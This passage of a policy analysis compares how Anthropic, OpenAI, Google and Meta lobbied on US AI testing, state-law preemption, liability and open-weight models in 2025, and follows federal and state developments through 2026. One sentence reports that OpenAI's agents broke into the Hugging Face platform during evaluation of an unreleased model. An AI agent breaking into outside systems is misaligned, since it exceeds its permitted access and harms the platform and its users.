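Google made much the same request for preemption but also outlined what should replace state law. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) called for "a unified national framework for frontier AI models" that would focus on national security. It did not say what the framework would require of developers. For uses of AI, as opposed to the models themselves, Google preferred to build on each industry's existing rules, since autocorrect does not pose the same risks as a medical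 system in an emergency room.

The comment's tone suited the new administration. Google wrote that AI policy had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks". But it also said the government's ability to evaluate frontier models was "particularly valuable" in areas where the government had unique expertise, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

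Google suggested that the Commerce Department and NIST create voluntary tests for major risks, write guidelines on security and on tightening safeguards as models improve, research safety benchmarks and protections against tampering, and help build a private testing industry. Google did not name the AI Safety Institute, but these tasks were close to the institute's existing work. The summary on Google's blog mentioned only "protocols and benchmarks around potential risks".

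Google supported a few of Biden's remaining policies. It recommended keeping the existing risk-management guidelines for national-security uses of AI. It also cited with approval a 2024 White House memorandum on how agencies should buy AI, one of two memoranda that Trump had already ordered his budget office to revise.

Google's comment proposed an international norm of "home government" testing. A developer whose model had abilities relevant to national security would work with its own government on a narrow, scientifically rigorous assessment. Other countries would agree to accept the result and let the company sell the model without further government tests. Google summed this up as "test once, run everywhere". For example, the Commerce Department might test a Gemini model's ability to help with cyberattacks, and Britain or Japan would rely on the findings.

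This would save developers money and expose sensitive details to fewer people. It also gave Google a commercial reason to want competent testers in Washington, because foreign governments would be unwise to rely on a weak American assessment.

But the norm would discourage a second government from testing a model, and two teams may find different flaws. The British institute had already tested American models alongside its American counterpart. If every country adopted the norm, the United States would also have to accept Beijing's assessment of DeepSeek. Google partly avoided this problem by referring to work with "aligned countries" on the underlying standards, though it did not explicitly limit the norm to them.

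### Disclosure and liability

Google wanted the United States to oppose laws that would force developers to reveal trade secrets, help competitors copy their products or show attackers how to get around a model's safeguards. It recommended model cards instead, which are short public documents describing a model and its testing, and called them "already an industry norm". Twelve days after making this recommendation, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. It published the card in mid-April, three weeks after the release.

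Google's objections are stronger against public disclosure than against the rule Trump had repealed, because a confidential report to officials does not in itself help a competitor or an attacker. Google did not discuss this difference.

Google proposed assigning liability for each step in building or using an AI system to whoever has the most control over that step. It added that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users." Developers would give the businesses that deploy their models information about training and human oversight, and those businesses would manage the risks of their own products.

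Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* objected that Google would escape responsibility even if someone used a future Gemini model to create a new pathogen. Google had a point about ordinary misuse. A developer often cannot see what a customer's product does, and a hospital that installs a chatbot knows its patients better than Google does. The pathogen case is different because the developer decides what the model learns, which requests it refuses and how thoroughly to test it before release. If responsibility depends on control, as Google argues, the developer should answer for carelessness in those steps, even if a criminal causes the harm. A blanket exemption for misuse would remove that responsibility and defeat much of the purpose of a law like SB 1047.

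### Meta's case for open-weight models

Meyer noted that Meta did not publicise its comment as the others did. This account of Meta's position relies on passages quoted by Platformer, which got a copy from the company. Platformer reported that Meta spent most of the document arguing for open models. All three companies also wanted the government to protect AI training on copyrighted material, and Meta went furthest by asking Trump to declare such training fair use in an executive order.

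Meta told the White House that open models were essential if the United States was to beat China in AI, and that export controls on them "would take the U.S. out of that race". A company that sells access to a model can refuse customers in China, but one that posts the weights online cannot realistically keep them from any country. Banning the export of weights to China would therefore in effect ban publishing them. Developers around the world who wanted a free model would turn to DeepSeek or another Chinese company, which Meta said would then set the standard and spread "authoritarian values".

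No such control existed. A January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted the export of certain advanced closed-weight models, but not open-weight ones. Biden's order had not restricted open weights either. It asked the Commerce Department to study the question, and in July 2024 the department advised against restricting them for the time being. Meta (2024) submitted a long response to that study, with about nine pages on safety and risk management.

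Meta still had some reason to worry about restrictions on open models. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them linked to the military, had used a Llama model for military purposes. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for the ENFORCE Act, which could in effect have stopped American developers from releasing open-weight models, according to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*. Meta replied that Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American companies, according to Fortune (2024). Platformer noted that Meta did not mention the military use of Llama in its comment to the White House.

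Meta's argument is strongest when American and Chinese open models are about equally good. The Chinese military then gains little from Llama, while the United States would lose influence by withdrawing it. If an American model were well ahead, publishing it would do more to spread American technology, but it would also give China more capabilities it could not get elsewhere. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 therefore strengthened Meta's case.

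Meta's competitive argument did less to answer the concern about weapons. A terrorist can use an open model whichever country it comes from, and the developer cannot recall it or restore safeguards that someone has removed. Voluntary testing before release would address part of that risk without export controls. OpenAI was less absolute than Meta, writing that controls on model weights, "if any", should balance protecting American technology against spreading it. Zuckerberg was still making the competitive argument in August 2026, when Meta released new open-weight models and he complained of American "restrictions" that benefited "foreign labs" (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

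## Where the companies disagreed and what later events show

The table compares the four companies' requests of March 2025. "Silent" marks a subject that a company's comment did not address.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing | For | For, in exchange for legal relief | For, with other countries accepting the results | Not quoted |
| Compulsory testing | If there is evidence of critical national-security risks | No, "purely voluntary" | Proposed voluntary tests; silent on a duty | Not quoted |
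| AI Safety Institute | Keep it | Perhaps "reimagine" it | Silent, but wanted similar work done | Not quoted |
| State AI laws | Silent | Preempt those on frontier model security | Preempt those on frontier models | Not quoted |
| Controls on open-weight models | Silent | Balanced, "if any" | Silent | Against |

Meta's entries come from the passages that Platformer quoted.

All four companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit whose other members were Amazon and Microsoft. In its comment of 14 March, *FMF Response* (2025), the Forum urged the government to keep testing models for national-security risks, including through voluntary evaluations before and after release. It also wanted test facilities at sites such as Sandia National Laboratories, and closer work with foreign testers such as Britain's institute. The Forum did not discuss compulsory testing, state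 laws or open weights, where its members had different interests. Its comment is the best sign that Meta accepted government testing in principle, though as a joint comment it did not bind individual members.

### Whether voluntary testing is enough

The government kept the AI Safety Institute, as Anthropic had asked, but in a form closer to what OpenAI had requested. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He also made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing, roughly the "front door" OpenAI had proposed.

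In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House gave CAISI more work, asking it to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks in partnership with their developers and to examine Chinese models for security flaws and political bias. The plan also encouraged open-weight models, which suited Meta, but did not make testing mandatory. Anthropic welcomed the testing provisions the day the plan was released. It regretted that the plan did not do more to require public reporting on safety tests, and it objected to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China again. No equally detailed response from OpenAI, Google or Meta has come to light.

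Google signed an agreement with CAISI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. Google's agreement left Meta as the only one of the four companies without one.

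By then, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos, had made testing urgent. The model, announced in April 2026, was so good at finding software flaws that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's chief executives, O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*. Trump planned to sign an order on testing on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The lobbying firm BGR reported in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and that some industry officials had wanted 14. The order Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days.

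Under that order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The scheme differs from Biden's reporting rule in almost every respect:

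| | Reporting rule, 2023 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Trigger | Amount of computation in training | Hacking ability, on a classified test |
| What officials receive | Information, including safety test results | Access to the model |
| Timing | From the planning of training onwards | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |

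Access is more useful than a report because officials can run their own tests. But a developer that stays out of the new scheme does not have to tell the government anything, whereas Biden's rule would at least have required it to disclose that it was training a very large model. The new order also does not mention biological weapons, the danger Anthropic had documented most fully in March 2025, although CAISI can still test models for that danger under its separate agreements.

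Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but criticised the administration for having "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The criticism is only partly fair, because Trump had ended the duty to report but kept the institute that did the testing.

### How the companies responded

OpenAI called the order an important step and published its own plan a day later. The plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), proposed making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI wanted CAISI's evaluation of the most capable models to be mandatory. This was a change from its position fifteen months earlier, when it had called for a "purely voluntary" partnership.

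Anthropic had also moved further by 10 June, when Amodei argued that Trump should have required testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers, and that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous releases (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). OpenAI's proposed evaluator would have had no such power, a contrast Khan drew in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). By mid-2026, the two companies agreed that testing should be compulsory but disagreed about what officials should be able to do when a model failed.

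Google made no comparable public response, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the administration feedback on a draft of the testing framework.

In late June, *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (Mickle, Tan and Frenkel) reported that officials had emailed Meta asking it to submit its models for review. Meta was then the only major American developer without an agreement. A Meta spokesperson, Francis Brennan, said the company was working through the details and hoped to sign soon. Meta had defended open-weight models in 2025, but its latest model, Muse Spark, departed from the open Llama line (Quartz, 2026). The company could therefore no longer answer every question about oversight by arguing for open weights.

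### The order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, two days after Amodei called for a power to block releases, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company could comply only by switching both models off for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order.

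The department used export controls. Trump had specified in his order of 2 June that its testing provisions did not authorize compulsory licensing, but that did not limit powers the government already had under other laws.

Mickle and colleagues traced the decision to a paper by Amazon researchers, who had found a weakness in Fable that attackers might exploit. The White House gave Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so it is hard for an outsider to judge who was right.

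The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Altman wrote on X, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

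The episode weakens the case for the bargain OpenAI proposed in 2025, in which companies would cooperate in return for more predictable treatment. Anthropic had worked with American and British government testers for weeks before launching Fable, and the product still went offline for 18 days. The government could not always rely on voluntary cooperation either. Amodei had refused requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

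It was also awkward for Anthropic, which in March 2025 had written about the government's capacity to test but said little about limits on what officials could do with the results. Now the company insisted that any power to block a model should rest on a statute and a fair, transparent process. On the day Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had warned that the NSA director's discretion could be used against companies in conflict with the government. He named Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the Pentagon. The Commerce Department acted under a different power, and nothing public proves a political motive, but the risk he described was clearly plausible.

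Google's hope that countries would accept one another's tests also looks harder to achieve. Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch". They are unlikely to rely on an American assessment when the benchmark is classified and a bad result could leave their citizens without the product.

### The testing framework since August

On 4 August the White House presented its finished framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that all the companies present agreed to it. No announcement has been found that Meta signed the separate CAISI agreement, but from August it was at least part of the federal scheme.

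The White House did not publish the framework, so most of what is known comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but defines neither term. Officials from several agencies review each model, and the developer has to limit its own employees' access during the review. The framework excludes open-weight models, which exempts Meta's open models from federal review but also those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models were among those that worried Washington most. Nolan also reported an argument that the exclusion could hurt developers of open models by pushing customers towards "government-approved" closed products.

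Officials also asked for models as close to launch as possible, but a review at that point misses dangers that arise during development. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while the company was evaluating an unreleased model. A review shortly before launch would have come too late. Biden's rule only required reports, so it probably would not have prevented the break-in either, but officials would have learned earlier what OpenAI was building.

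Critics from quite different camps objected to the scheme. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had sympathised with OpenAI's complaints about state bills, said the administration seemed set to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. The left-leaning Center for American Progress called it de facto licensing that was "voluntary" in name only. That description fits the events of June better than the framework itself, which companies can still decline to join. But outsiders do not know what happens to a company that declines. The White House had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

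At the end of September all four companies, along with Nvidia and xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised independent audits, internal controls on their models, and a board committee to review progress. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Zuckerberg described it as a start. Federal policy had in effect returned to voluntary pledges like the one the same four companies had made to Biden in July 2023.

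Later events support the main claims Anthropic made about testing in March 2025. Dangerous cyber abilities appeared within about a year, and the government did need its own experts. OpenAI and Google can point out that every major developer except Meta agreed to testing without being legally required to. But Meta stayed out of such agreements for more than a year after OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and OpenAI stopped arguing that voluntary testing was enough.

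### Who should regulate while Congress has not

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that preemption would need an act of Congress. The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Anthropic opposed the moratorium on state AI laws as "too blunt an instrument". It shared the administration's dislike of a patchwork of state laws, but wanted states to be able to act if Congress did not. When Senator Ted Cruz asked OpenAI's Sam Altman about a ten-year "learning period" for the states, Altman said he was not sure what that meant, but that a single, light-touch federal approach sounded great. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging senators to pass the moratorium.

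The administration then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In the Action Plan, it recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds. After Republicans failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, Trump signed an order in December 2025 creating an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that the department later joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

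None of this cancels a state law by itself. A president can direct lawyers and attach conditions to some grants, but only a federal statute, a valid regulation made under one, or a court ruling can displace state law. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025 largely on these grounds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

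Congress came closer to a compromise in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft that would preempt certain state laws for three years. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, the draft would also establish CAISI in law, create federal oversight of frontier models, and preempt only state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. This resembles the exchange OpenAI had proposed, but the draft specifies the federal government's role.

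OpenAI called the draft a productive step. Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Anthropic's own framework (2026) would let federal law displace state rules only on the specific functions Congress chose to take over, such as catastrophic-risk testing. It also said that complying with federal rules should not give a company immunity under state law. OpenAI had asked in 2025 for liability protection for companies that took part in federal testing, so the two were still far apart on liability.

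### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

While Congress argued, two of the largest states passed their own laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Both are much milder than SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI and Meta opposed in 2024.

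Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. The law probably added relatively little work for the company, since Anthropic said much of its compliance framework had evolved from practices it had followed for years. Anthropic also supported the RAISE Act, while calling for a federal law.

OpenAI had urged California to accept federal or European commitments as compliance with SB 53. By the end of 2025 it was supporting the RAISE Act, and in July 2026 Lehane praised SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). In March 2025 he had presented state legislation mainly as an obstacle, but now he described it as a route to a national standard. He still wanted Washington to do the technical testing, and warned states against "policy creep".

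Meta's shift was less clear. After Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a Meta spokesman called it a positive step towards balanced regulation, but the company was also funding political groups to back state candidates who favoured light regulation of AI. Meta has no position on record on the RAISE Act, and Google has none on either law, although Google had asked for preemption more plainly than Meta had.

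Political donations also complicate OpenAI's record. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposed Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave as an individual, so the donations don't prove company policy, but they seem inconsistent with Lehane's praise for the law. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

Three large states have passed fairly similar frontier safety laws, which OpenAI itself found workable. This weakens OpenAI and Google's prediction of 50 conflicting standards for frontier safety. The prediction holds up better for AI in general, because states have kept passing separate rules on chatbots and automated decisions. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, was also right to warn that states would write their own rules without a federal foundation for AI governance, in a March 2025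 comment quoted by Just Security.

The exchange OpenAI had offered never took place. The government got access to frontier models without giving their developers relief from state law. According to Duball, Congress was at an impasse by September 2026 and Trump still opposed federal AI legislation, even though he had urged Congress in June to override state rules. Trump's approach would remove state law without putting much in its place, which was also Dean Ball's objection to OpenAI's plan in 2025.

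As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws. SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect within weeks. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, will decide in January whether to take up preemption again.
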